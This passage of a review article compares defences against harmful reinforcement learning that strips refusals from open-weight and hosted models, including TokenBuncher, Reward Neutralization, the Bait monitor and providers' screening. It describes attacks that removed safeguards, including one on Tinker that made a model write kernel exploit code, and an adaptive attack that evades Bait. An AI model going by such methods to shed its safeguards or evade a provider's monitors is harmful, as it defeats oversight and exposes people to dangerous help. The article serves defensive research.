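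Cao describes the defence's goal as keeping the expected reward low and nearly constant, whatever grader the attacker uses. Defending against GRPO requires a stricter condition, because GRPO learns from score differences within a group of answers, however low the average is. Only identical answers would get equal scores from every possible grader. Short refusals are closer to identical than long ones, but they can still vary.

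The attacks lasted 200 steps, and the tests used 20 requests per area that were not in the defensive training data. The table shows harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Model | Before the attack | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 0.0 | 1.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, defended | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
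| Qwen2.5-7B, defended | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Ministral-8B, ordinary | 0.3 | 5.8 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Ministral-8B, defended | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

No defended model scored above 2.0, and Ministral-8B's score did not change. Qwen2.5-7B is the least reassuring case because its defended version was still becoming more harmful when the test ended, and its ordinary version also changed slowly, reaching only 2.5 after 50 steps. Cao's summary that ordinary models deteriorate to between 7 and 9 within 50 steps does not fit this model. Two hundred steps may have been too short a test for it.

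The same grader supplied the attack's rewards and measured the harm, which probably inflates the scores of the ordinary models, since they were trained to score well on it. The low scores of the defended models are harder to attribute to this bias, because the attack failed even on the grader it trained against. But it may not have failed for the reason Cao intended. If the rewards had given the model nothing to learn from, its answers should hardly have changed, yet the one answer the paper prints from a defended model after 185 steps is a garbled fragment, not a short refusal.

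Cao did not test the defended models on mathematics, general knowledge or harmless requests, so it is unknown whether the defence makes them less useful for ordinary tasks. Very short refusals also leave people with legitimate reasons to ask without an explanation or a safer alternative. The evidence also covers only GRPO and two areas of harm. A developer would need separate training for every other area, and Cao did not test whether defences for many areas would work together in one model.

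### Why certainty leaves little to learn

Feng and colleagues started from an observation about ordinary reinforcement learning. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics for 1,000 steps, its accuracy rose and the entropy of its answers fell. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) × log p(v)

The sum is over every token v in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the probability the model gives that token. Feng and colleagues average the entropy over the tokens of an answer. They reasoned that reinforcement learning works by using up entropy, as the model settles on the answers that get the highest reward. If the developer had already made the model settle on refusals to harmful requests, an attacker would have little entropy left to use.

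They support this with a theorem. The gradient is the direction and size of the change that training makes to the weights, and for the reward objective the theorem covers:

size of the gradient ≤ C × √(mean entropy)

The constant C depends on the largest possible reward, how far the model has drifted from its reference copy, and how strongly the weights affect the model's predictions. The table shows the square root for some simple predictions, using natural logarithms.

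| Prediction | Entropy | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tokens, equally likely | 2.30 | 1.52 |
| Two tokens, equally likely | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| One token at 99%, another at 1% | 0.056 | 0.24 |
| One token at 99.99%, another at 0.01% | 0.0010 | 0.032 |

Suppose a model begins its refusals with a word to which it gives probability p. When it samples that word and the grader penalises the answer, the direct gradient on the word's logit is proportional to 1 − p. The gradient is half its maximum size at p = 0.5 and a hundredth at p = 0.99. The model could learn much more from an answer that began differently, but at p = 0.99 it produces one only about once in a hundred attempts.

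The proof shows that the gradient depends on the chance that two answers to the same request would differ, and that this chance is never greater than the entropy. The proof doesn't rely on comparing answers within a group, so it also applies to algorithms that compare answers to different requests.

The theorem is weaker than it may look. Its limit depends on the square root of entropy, so entropy has to fall a hundredfold to lower the limit tenfold. The proof uses the entropy of the whole answer, which is roughly the sum over its tokens, so a long refusal needs lower entropy per token than a short one for the same limit. For example, a refusal of 30 tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each has a total of about 0.3. The theorem also leaves out GRPO's rescaling of rewards, which can magnify small differences between them.

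The theorem limits each update but does not guarantee that entropy stays low after many updates. It also applies only to requests that the model is certain how to answer, and the model may be much less certain if the attacker's requests differ from the ones the developer used.

### Entropy as the reward

The simplest version of the defence, which trains a model directly to lower its entropy on a set of harmful requests, had this problem. After harmful RL, Qwen2.5-7B with this protection gave harmful answers to 42.5% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 78.6% for the undefended model. On HarmBench, the gap was smaller, at 40.5% against 45.0%. Feng and colleagues found that some answers to the attacker's requests still earned positive rewards in the first ten steps, so the attack had answers to reinforce.

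TokenBuncher uses reinforcement learning to lower the entropy of a model's answers to harmful requests. The model writes four answers to each request, and answers with lower average entropy receive a higher reward. Because the model samples its own answers, training also covers less common replies that an attacker might otherwise reinforce. For harmless requests, the reward falls as the model's predictions diverge from the original model's, which is meant to preserve its normal behaviour. Feng and colleagues trained each model for 200 steps, using 10,000 harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset and 800 harmless questions.

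The entropy reward favours whichever answer the model can give with most certainty, whether or not it is a refusal, so the method depends on starting with a model that already refuses. A test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with weak safeguards, is consistent with this. TokenBuncher reduced the share of StrongREJECT requests that the model answered harmfully from 37.4% to 12.1%. Harmful RL then raised the share only to 12.5%, but the defended model was already giving harmful answers before the attack.

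### Noise behind the refusal

Feng and colleagues found a weakness of low entropy as a defence by examining the less likely tokens. Entropy training puts almost all the probability on one token, such as the first word of a refusal, but hardly changes the order of the others. If an attack weakens the refusal, the words that would begin a harmful answer still rank near the top.

A second part of TokenBuncher, the Token Noiser, scrambles that queue. For harmful requests, it trains the model towards a target in which the preferred token has a probability of 1 − λ and all the others share λ at random:

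target for another token v = λ × z(v) ÷ (sum of z over the other tokens)

Each z is a random number between 0 and 1, and λ is 0.01. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the average share would be one ten-millionth. These probabilities are too small to matter in normal use, but an attack that takes probability away from the refusal passes much of it to random tokens. It then amplifies the noise along with the harmful content, and the answers become incoherent.

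The noise works against the goal of low entropy. Spreading 1% of the probability over 100,000 tokens gives an entropy of about 0.17, three times as much as putting that 1% on a single token. Feng and colleagues therefore train for low entropy alone during the first eighth of the steps, then alternate between the two goals. They report that the model's refusals remain coherent. Their harmfulness tests discarded very unlikely tokens when sampling answers, so the noise would rarely have appeared in those answers.

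To find out what the noise adds, they attacked Qwen2.5-7B with and without it:

| Defence | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | WMDP-evil | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy only | 2.2% | 46.7% | 89.0% | 57.2% |
| Low entropy and noise | 0.3% | 8.0% | 68.8% | 45.1% |

Low entropy alone kept the model refusing StrongREJECT requests. But the model scored 46.7% on WMDP-evil, the multiple-choice test with stated harmful purposes, compared with 15% for the ordinary model before any attack. The attack had evidently changed the model's behaviour in a way that StrongREJECT did not detect. With the noise, the WMDP-evil score was 8.0%, and the model's score in school mathematics fell by about 19 points during the attack.

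These results show that the gradient does not vanish in practice, since a model that learned nothing would have kept its mathematical ability, so the noise is essential. It mattered even more when Feng and colleagues attacked the entropy mechanism directly. The rate of harmful answers to StrongREJECT requests was then 71.9% without the noise and 1.6% with it.

### Results against four algorithms

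In the main tests, Feng and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B with each of four algorithms: PPO, GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++. All four reward answers that beat a baseline and differ mainly in how they calculate it. The table gives the lowest and highest result over the four algorithms.

| Model after harmful RL | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT, undefended | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT, TokenBuncher | WMDP-evil, undefended | WMDP-evil, TokenBuncher |
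|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.4–79.2% | 0.0–1.0% | 50.0–51.5% | 3.4–9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0–79.9% | 0.0–1.3% | 63.4–65.4% | 4.3–8.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 80.8–86.3% | 0.0–1.9% | 41.3–50.2% | 5.4–10.7% |

Results on HarmBench were similar, with no defended model above 1.25%. The highest figure on either test, 1.92%, is six of the 313 StrongREJECT requests. The individual results for the defended models average 0.60%, not the 0.28% given in the paper's text, but this discrepancy does not change the conclusion.

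The second evaluator, which marks harmful usefulness out of 10, gave the smallest defended model, Qwen2.5-3B, an average of 1.88 on StrongREJECT after the PPO attack, although the main evaluator had found no harmful answers. Since no answer can score more than 10, at least 18.8% must have scored above zero. The second evaluator was supposed to give zero to refusals and incoherent text, so either it misjudged some garbled answers or the main evaluator missed some partial help. The two larger models never averaged more than 1.2 on either test.

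A model that scores 5% on WMDP-evil, far below chance, is mostly failing to choose an option because it refuses or responds incoherently. It may still contain the knowledge being tested. TokenBuncher blocks access to a model's knowledge without removing it.

The main tests favoured the defence in one respect, because the attack used a familiar kind of material. The attacker's requests came from BeaverTails, which also supplied the requests for the defensive training, although the test requests came from elsewhere. Patcher's protection against supervised attacks had also depended heavily on familiar data.

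### Costs for ordinary use

In tests by Feng and colleagues, TokenBuncher had little effect on the models' ordinary performance. Across the three models and three general benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-Pro), no score moved by more than 2.6 points, and four of the nine rose. Lower entropy could in principle make a model repetitive, so they also tested the models on creative tasks. Average ratings for elaboration, flexibility, fluency and originality were around 4 with or without the defence, and none changed by more than 0.09.

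Needless refusal increased slightly, though much less than it had with the defences built for supervised attacks. On XSTest, the share of harmless requests the models answered fell from 90.8% to 88.4% for Qwen2.5-3B, from 98.4% to 96.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 96.8% to 93.6% for Ministral-8B. The share of unsafe requests they answered fell much more; for Ministral-8B, it fell from 33.0% to 1.5%.

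People download open-weight models partly to train them further, so a defence that prevented this would remove much of the reason to release them. Feng and colleagues trained the defended Qwen2.5-3B on number puzzles by supervised fine-tuning and on school mathematics by reinforcement learning. Both times it improved about as fast as the undefended model. They also trained it on human preferences. After each kind of training, they attacked the model with harmful RL, and it gave harmful answers to at most 0.64% of requests.

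These results are encouraging, but none of the tasks was close to the subjects that the model refuses. A hospital that wants a model to discuss poisons, or a security company that wants one to analyse malicious software, would train it on requests similar to those that TokenBuncher makes it refuse with near certainty. The defence might slow that training, or the training might trigger the defence's noise. Whether either happens is an open question, and it matters more to some legitimate users than a small gain in mathematics scores.

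### Where the protection weakened

Feng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to test the defence against a range of attacks adapted to it. Nearly all the attacks left the rate of harmful answers at or below 3.1%. The exception was training on requests of a very different kind from those in the defensive data, after which the model gave harmful answers to 13.5% of HarmBench requests and 14.1% of StrongREJECT requests.

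That is still far below the undefended model's 45.0% and 78.6%. The second evaluator gave the weakened model an average of 5.32 on HarmBench, compared with 4.20 for the undefended model before an attack and 9.04 after one. By that measure, the attack left the defended model somewhat more harmful than a normal release, but much less harmful than an undefended model after harmful RL.

Adding some of the unfamiliar requests to the defensive data and training for another 100 steps brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0.5% or less. Feng and colleagues argue that large developers have the resources for such broad coverage. They probably do, but the repair worked because the researchers already knew which requests the attacker would use. Once the weights are public, a developer who discovers a gap can fix it only in later models.

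TokenBuncher also protects less well if the attacker uses supervised training on harmful answers before harmful RL. It is not designed to stop supervised training, which can move the model away from the near-certain refusals the defence depends on. Some harmful behaviour returned after this two-stage attack, though the model also lost general ability. Adding part of SEAM, a defence against supervised attacks, made that loss much more severe. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that current defences against supervised training are imperfect and that an attacker willing to accept a less capable model can still obtain harmful answers.

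### Tests still missing

Each paper presents its method as the first effective or purpose-built defence against harmful RL. Feng and colleagues published TokenBuncher three months after Reward Neutralization appeared but did not compare the two, although both studies used Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B. In November 2026, Huang and colleagues described defence against harmful RL on AI agents as underexplored, and their method needs a provider that controls how the model generates answers. So few researchers work on the problem that the best evidence for each defence comes from its designers. Several earlier defences failed when other teams attacked them, which is a good reason to wait for independent results.

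The length of the attacks is another limitation. Zloczower and colleagues suggest a check from older research on adversarial attacks, which is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack becomes more successful. TokenBuncher passes within the range tested. Its harmful scores on Qwen2.5-7B were the same after 500 steps as after 200, at 1.25% on HarmBench and 1.92% on StrongREJECT. Reward Neutralization does not clearly pass, since the defended Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 1.5 to 2.0 between 100 and 200 steps.

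Feng and colleagues also give a rough estimate of how much computing time a defence would have to withstand. Other developers took between 500 and 2,560 processor-hours to turn a base model into an assistant without any safety training. An attacker willing to use that much has no need to break a defence if a suitable base model is available. At the speed Feng and colleagues report, the 500-step attack would have taken about eight processor-hours. Attacks lasting between eight and 500 processor-hours are untested.

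Model size is only slightly less of a concern than it was for the first experiments. After GRPO, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to 0.3% of StrongREJECT requests with TokenBuncher and 78.9% without it. This is the largest model on which either method has been tested, but the largest open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. The only reasoning model tested began with weak safeguards, so there is no result for a strongly aligned model that reasons before it answers.

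Neither paper tested weight editing. The entropy theorem limits what a model can learn from rewards, so it doesn't cover edits made without training. TokenBuncher's noise might still spoil an edited model's answers, or the edit might leave the noise inactive. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested weight editing against other defences in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, and found that it undid most of SEAM's protection and part of TAR's. A developer considering TokenBuncher could easily run the same kind of test before release.

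## Attacks and defences on hosted training services

Unlike the publisher of open weights, a company that trains models for customers on its own machines can watch the training and intervene. Huang and colleagues showed that harmful RL can still succeed on a commercial service, and proposed a way for providers to detect it from the rewards.

### What a provider can see

The provider of a hosted training service can inspect or control up to five parts of a job: the prompts, the rewards, the sampled answers, the weight updates and the finished model.

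The prompts in a training job show its subject but not its aim. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests requires the same kind of prompt list as training it to comply, and Liu and colleagues used the same 64 requests for both. The rewards are better evidence of the aim, because a model will learn to comply if the grader consistently scores harmful answers above refusals, whatever the customer says the project is for.

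The provider can also run a classifier over the sampled answers and compare its labels with the rewards. But early in an attack, a well-protected model refuses almost every request, so there is little to compare. By the time harmful answers are common, the training has already removed much of the model's safeguards.

The provider can test the finished model and refuse to serve it. It can also decline to apply an update or filter the model's output. Retraining the model does not remove an output filter, because the filter is a separate program, but a customer who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

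How much the provider sees depends on the design of the service. OpenAI runs the customer's grader, records the average reward at each step, and saves prompts, answers and scores whenever it validates the model. On AWS's Bedrock, a customer's rule-based grader is Python code that runs on Amazon's Lambda service. Tinker's customers write their own training loop, so Thinking Machines, which runs Tinker, may receive only a loss calculated from the rewards.

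### The attack on Tinker

Huang and colleagues used Tinker as an ordinary customer would. Their program supplied requests from the BeaverTails dataset and a grader that rewarded harmful answers, while Tinker generated the answers and updated the model. The attack worked even though Tinker trains only a small set of added weights (LoRA). The table shows the average harmful score of GPT-OSS-20B, as judged by Qwen3-8B.

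| Test requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 5.3 | 53.0 |
| AdvBench | 0.2 | 67.7 |
| HarmBench | 0.3 | 79.2 |
| Average of the three | 1.9 | 66.6 |

The paper's average before the attack, 0.21, leaves out BeaverTails. With all three tests included, the average rose by 64.7 points rather than the reported 66.4, a difference that barely affects the conclusion. The score measures the average degree of harm, so the 66.6 after the attack does not mean that the model complied with two thirds of the requests.

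A bigger problem is that the paper doesn't establish that the attack works on the full-size Inkling, Thinking Machines' own model, which the abstract names as an example of a model whose safeguards the attack can completely subvert. The scores above are for GPT-OSS-20B, and the only Inkling experiment the paper describes used a smaller model, Inkling-Small, on a single task. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), Inkling has 975 billion parameters, nearly 50 times as many as GPT-OSS-20B. The paper also doesn't break down the $20 cost or say which model $20 was enough to attack.

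The researchers connected Inkling-Small to coding tools and asked it to exploit a known flaw in the Linux kernel. The original model refused. The altered model analysed the flaw, ran the tools and produced attack code, though the paper does not report testing the code on a live system. This is better evidence of ability than the example printed for GPT-OSS-20B, which answered a related question with text only and, in its written reasoning, decided to give generic instructions.

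GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning had changed from planning a refusal to planning an answer, even though the grader scored only the final answers. A provider that can read a model's reasoning during training can therefore also look for this change.

Hosted training also gives attackers access to hardware. Inkling's weights are public, but running them at full precision takes at least two terabytes of GPU memory, for example 16 H200 processors, and training takes more. A customer of a hosted service doesn't need to have this equipment. Checks by the provider could therefore stop anyone without access to a cluster from attacking a very large open-weight model, while for a small one they mostly make the attack less convenient.

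Huang and colleagues deleted the altered model and said they would inform providers before publication. They released code for both the attack and the defence, so providers should expect that others can repeat the attack.

### Planting harmful answers

Their defence, Bait, gets around the shortage of harmful answers early in training by supplying some. The provider first trains a separate model to answer harmful requests. During a customer's job, it replaces some of the sampled answers with answers from this model and sends the whole group to the customer's grader without revealing which ones it planted. It then calculates:

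reward divergence = mean reward of the planted answers − mean reward of the other answers

Suppose the model's own four answers to a harmful request earn 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.5, as in the earlier example, and two planted answers earn 0.8 and 0.9. The means are 0.15 and 0.85, so the reward divergence is 0.70. The grader scores the planted answers higher, and Bait treats the grader as harmful.

Bait then reverses the sign of every reward in the group. The model's own answers now count as 0, 0, −0.1 and −0.5, which also reverses their advantages:

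| The model's own answer | Reward | Advantage without Bait | Advantage with Bait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −0.73 | 0.73 |
| Refusal | 0 | −0.73 | 0.73 |
| Refusal with some information | 0.1 | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| Partial compliance | 0.5 | 1.70 | −1.70 |

The customer's harmful reward now trains the model to refuse. Bait leaves the planted answers out of the update, so the model does not learn from them directly. Liu and colleagues failed to repair an attacked model by reversing the reward. But Bait starts reversing the reward while the model still refuses most requests, so it has many refusals to reinforce.

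With a harmless task, the divergence should be negative. For example, a grader might give 1 for a correct sum and 0 otherwise. If the model gets two of four sums right and both planted answers are wrong, the divergence is −0.5 and the rewards stay as they are.

Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how often Bait misses a group scored by a harmful grader:

chance of a miss ≤ 2 × exp(−n × β² ÷ 2C²)

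Here n is the number of planted answers or the number of other answers, whichever is smaller, β is the expected divergence, and C is the highest possible reward. With six planted answers, the paper's default, and β equal to 70% of C, the limit is 46%, which is a weak guarantee. But in the experiments, Bait missed fewer than 10% of such groups throughout training.

The published algorithm plants answers in only a random half of the groups. It doesn't specify what happens in the other half, which has no planted answers from which to calculate a divergence. A provider would have to decide how to handle those groups before using the method.

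### How well Bait worked

Huang and colleagues tested Bait on models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on a mixture of harmful requests and a harmless multi-step task. The task was making 12 from two playing cards, doing chores in a simulated house (AlfWorld) or buying products from a simulated online shop (WebShop). The harmful scores are averages over three runs on BeaverTails requests.

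| Model and harmless task | Harmful score, no defence | Harmful score, Bait | Task accuracy, no defence | Task accuracy, Bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, cards | 28.6 ± 2.9 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, cards | 37.1 ± 5.0 | 9.5 ± 1.5 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, cards | 13.9 ± 1.6 | 8.4 ± 1.2 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, cards | 11.2 ± 0.6 | 7.0 ± 0.2 | 100.0% | 99.9% |
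| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AlfWorld | 59.4 ± 5.4 | 14.5 ± 11.5 | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, WebShop | 61.1 ± 1.4 | 22.0 ± 14.0 | 62.0% | 61.1% |

Bait lowered the harmful score in every row, and the models learned their harmless tasks about as well as they did without it. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had scored 6.75 before training, so the attack had almost no effect on it when Bait was used. The defence also worked when the attacker's requests came from two datasets that the provider had not used to train its harmful model. The scores on these were 6.6 and 6.8 with Bait, compared with 14.5 and 18.2 without it.

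The WebShop result is much less reassuring. If the ±14.0 is a standard deviation, at least one of the three runs must have ended with a harmful score of about 30 or more. AlfWorld varied almost as much. A provider needs protection in every job, and an average hides the runs that failed. The paper doesn't give the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score before training, so some of the remaining harm may predate it.

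The 8-billion-parameter model is a weak test of Bait for a different reason. Its score reached only 11.2 without any defence, so Bait had little to prevent. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models resist the attack better, but in the GRP-Obliteration study the larger model of each pair generally ended up more harmful. The larger models tested with Bait may have needed a longer attack. GPT-OSS-20B reached 53 on the same kind of requests on Tinker, and nobody has published a test of Bait against an attack that successful on a model of that size.

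Qwen3-8B both supplied the harmful rewards and judged the results, which could make the undefended models look more harmful than they are. However, the provider's harmful model was trained with a different grader and separate data, as it would have to be in practice.

Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about Bait and adapted to it. The share of harmful groups that Bait missed rose from about 5% to about 30%, but the final harmful score was 6.2, compared with 6.9 for the ordinary attack. The adaptive attack reached 13.7 when each group had only one planted answer. The researchers tested only one adaptive strategy and leave others to future work.

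Bait added 3.8% to training time and 46.7% to GPU memory, mainly because the provider has to keep the harmful model running. The provider must also guard that model because it is itself dangerous. The planted answers go to customers, including malicious ones, so a sensible provider would keep usable detail out of those answers.

### Whether Bait fits real services

Huang and colleagues ran all of these tests on their own system because Tinker's interface does not let a customer change how the provider samples answers or updates the model. Thinking Machines could make such changes itself, but to use Bait it would also have to receive the rewards and calculate the update from them. Customers' programs now turn the rewards into a loss, so the provider can neither measure the divergence nor be sure that reversing a sign has the intended effect.

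Planting answers as bait works better on a service like OpenAI's, where the platform runs the grader and calculates the update. But before training starts, such a platform could probably run a simpler test by using the customer's grader to score a stock of harmful answers and refusals and seeing which score higher. That would avoid sending harmful text to anyone. Planted answers would still help if the grader changed during training or ran on the customer's own computers.

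A provider can also combine checks on the service with defences in the model's weights. Feng and colleagues name OpenAI's service, Tinker and Bedrock among the settings TokenBuncher is meant to protect.

### False alarms and safety research

Early in training, Bait flagged up to 75% of the groups from harmless tasks. Most of these false alarms had no effect. When a model can't yet do a task, its own answers and the planted ones all earn 0. Bait treats the resulting divergence of exactly 0 as suspicious, but reversing the sign of zeros changes nothing. The alarms became rarer as the models improved.

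Card arithmetic, chores and shopping are easy cases, however, because none of them is close to a subject that a model might refuse. If a security company rewarded detailed explanations of how malicious software works, a planted answer full of technical detail could outscore the model's own cautious ones, and Bait would then train the model to be less helpful at the customer's task. Huang and colleagues did not test such a case or measure whether reversed rewards make a model refuse harmless questions.

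Safety researchers face a similar problem, which depends on the kind of check. A researcher who trains a model to refuse more reliably has to upload harmful requests, which a screen for dangerous prompts may block. A check that uses bait should let that job through, because a grader that rewards refusals gives the planted answers low scores. Removing safeguards to measure a model's worst-case abilities, as Wallace and colleagues did at OpenAI, would trigger both checks, as would Huang and colleagues' own experiment.

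If a training service secretly reversed the rewards, researchers studying harmful RL would see the model keep its safeguards and might wrongly report that it resists the attack. Stopping the job and giving a reason would protect the model just as well without corrupting the research.

Even an accurate check will mostly flag innocent customers if attacks are rare. Suppose one job in 1,000 is malicious, and a check catches 95% of malicious jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 jobs, it would flag 95 malicious ones and 999 innocent ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. These figures are invented, since no provider publishes real ones, but the example is a reason to have a person review an alarm before the provider closes an account.

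Providers could also exempt safety researchers from moderation. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warned that OpenAI's default moderation might obstruct some safety research and suggested that the company might lift it on request. Thinking Machines encourages researchers to use Tinker to study the risks of fine-tuning. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* invites projects such as building classifiers that recognise hazardous training data, which would require researchers to handle the kind of text that automated screening is meant to detect.

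### What providers check

OpenAI has published the most specific description of its checks. It automatically screens both the training prompts and the test prompts. After training, it tests the model in 13 categories, including violence, illicit advice and instructions for self-harm. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. A customer who pauses a job to try the unfinished model must also wait for safety screening.

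Testing the finished model is a sensible response to harmful RL, because it does not depend on recognising a suspicious prompt or grader. The attack's effects also tend to spread across subjects, which makes them easier to detect with a broad test. But OpenAI does not publish its thresholds or say how often the test catches a deliberately altered model. Its guide does not mention any screening of what a grader rewards, although OpenAI limits the types of grader. According to the Alignment Forum post, customers could not use humans or other companies' models as graders.

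OpenAI also limited the service to verified organisations at its launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1*. It closed fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and in July it stopped new jobs for organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Its notice does not link the closure to misuse. Because the service is closing, these checks are probably now more useful as a model for other providers than as protection for OpenAI's own customers.

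Microsoft lists reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini as generally available on its cloud, but offers it for GPT-5 only in a private preview. Customers who want to join have to contact their Microsoft account team.

Amazon's published position is less clear. One version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that automated classifiers may check what users send to models and what the models write, including models fine-tuned on Bedrock. It also warns customers that they may have to pay for fine-tuning jobs that fail because automated tests found answers inconsistent with a model developer's policies. Amazon therefore tested at least some customised models. A newer version, which AWS published for its European cloud, mentions neither fine-tuned models nor failed jobs. The tests may continue, but the newer version gives customers and regulators no evidence that they do.

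The newer version describes monitoring of models in use. Amazon keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days for most OpenAI models, but not for the open-weight gpt-oss models. It may suspend customers who break the rules. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automated classifiers that run once a customer deploys a customised version of Amazon's own Nova models. Such monitoring can catch a harmful model even if nothing looked wrong during training.

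Thinking Machines relies more on rules and on its power to withdraw access. Its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allow it to monitor customers, by automated or manual review, but do not require it to. It can suspend an account immediately for a security risk or a breach of its acceptable use policy, which bans uses that promote violence or harm. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers the company's own models, also forbids removing built-in safety measures to produce prohibited content. Because this rule depends on the customer's purpose, it leaves some room for legitimate research but would be hard to enforce automatically.

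None of these Thinking Machines documents describes routine screening of prompts or rewards, or a test that a customer's model must pass. The company may have unpublished checks, but if so, they did not stop Huang and colleagues from completing their attack.

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines presents hosted fine-tuning as a stage between access by request and full release. It considers this stage riskier than access by request but safer than full release, because the provider can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. It also acknowledges that refusals are not a durable safeguard in an open-weight model. Before releasing Inkling, it trained versions that complied with harmful requests and found that they added no new risk beyond existing open-weight models. If that finding is right, attackers who used Tinker to remove Inkling's safeguards would gain little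 that they could not get from other models.

The same reasoning would not apply to a more capable model whose weights the company had kept private. The provider's control over that model would be the main safeguard, and it would end once customers could download the versions they had trained. The terms allow customers to download certain open models and their own modified versions of them, but exclude the company's own models unless it agrees in writing.
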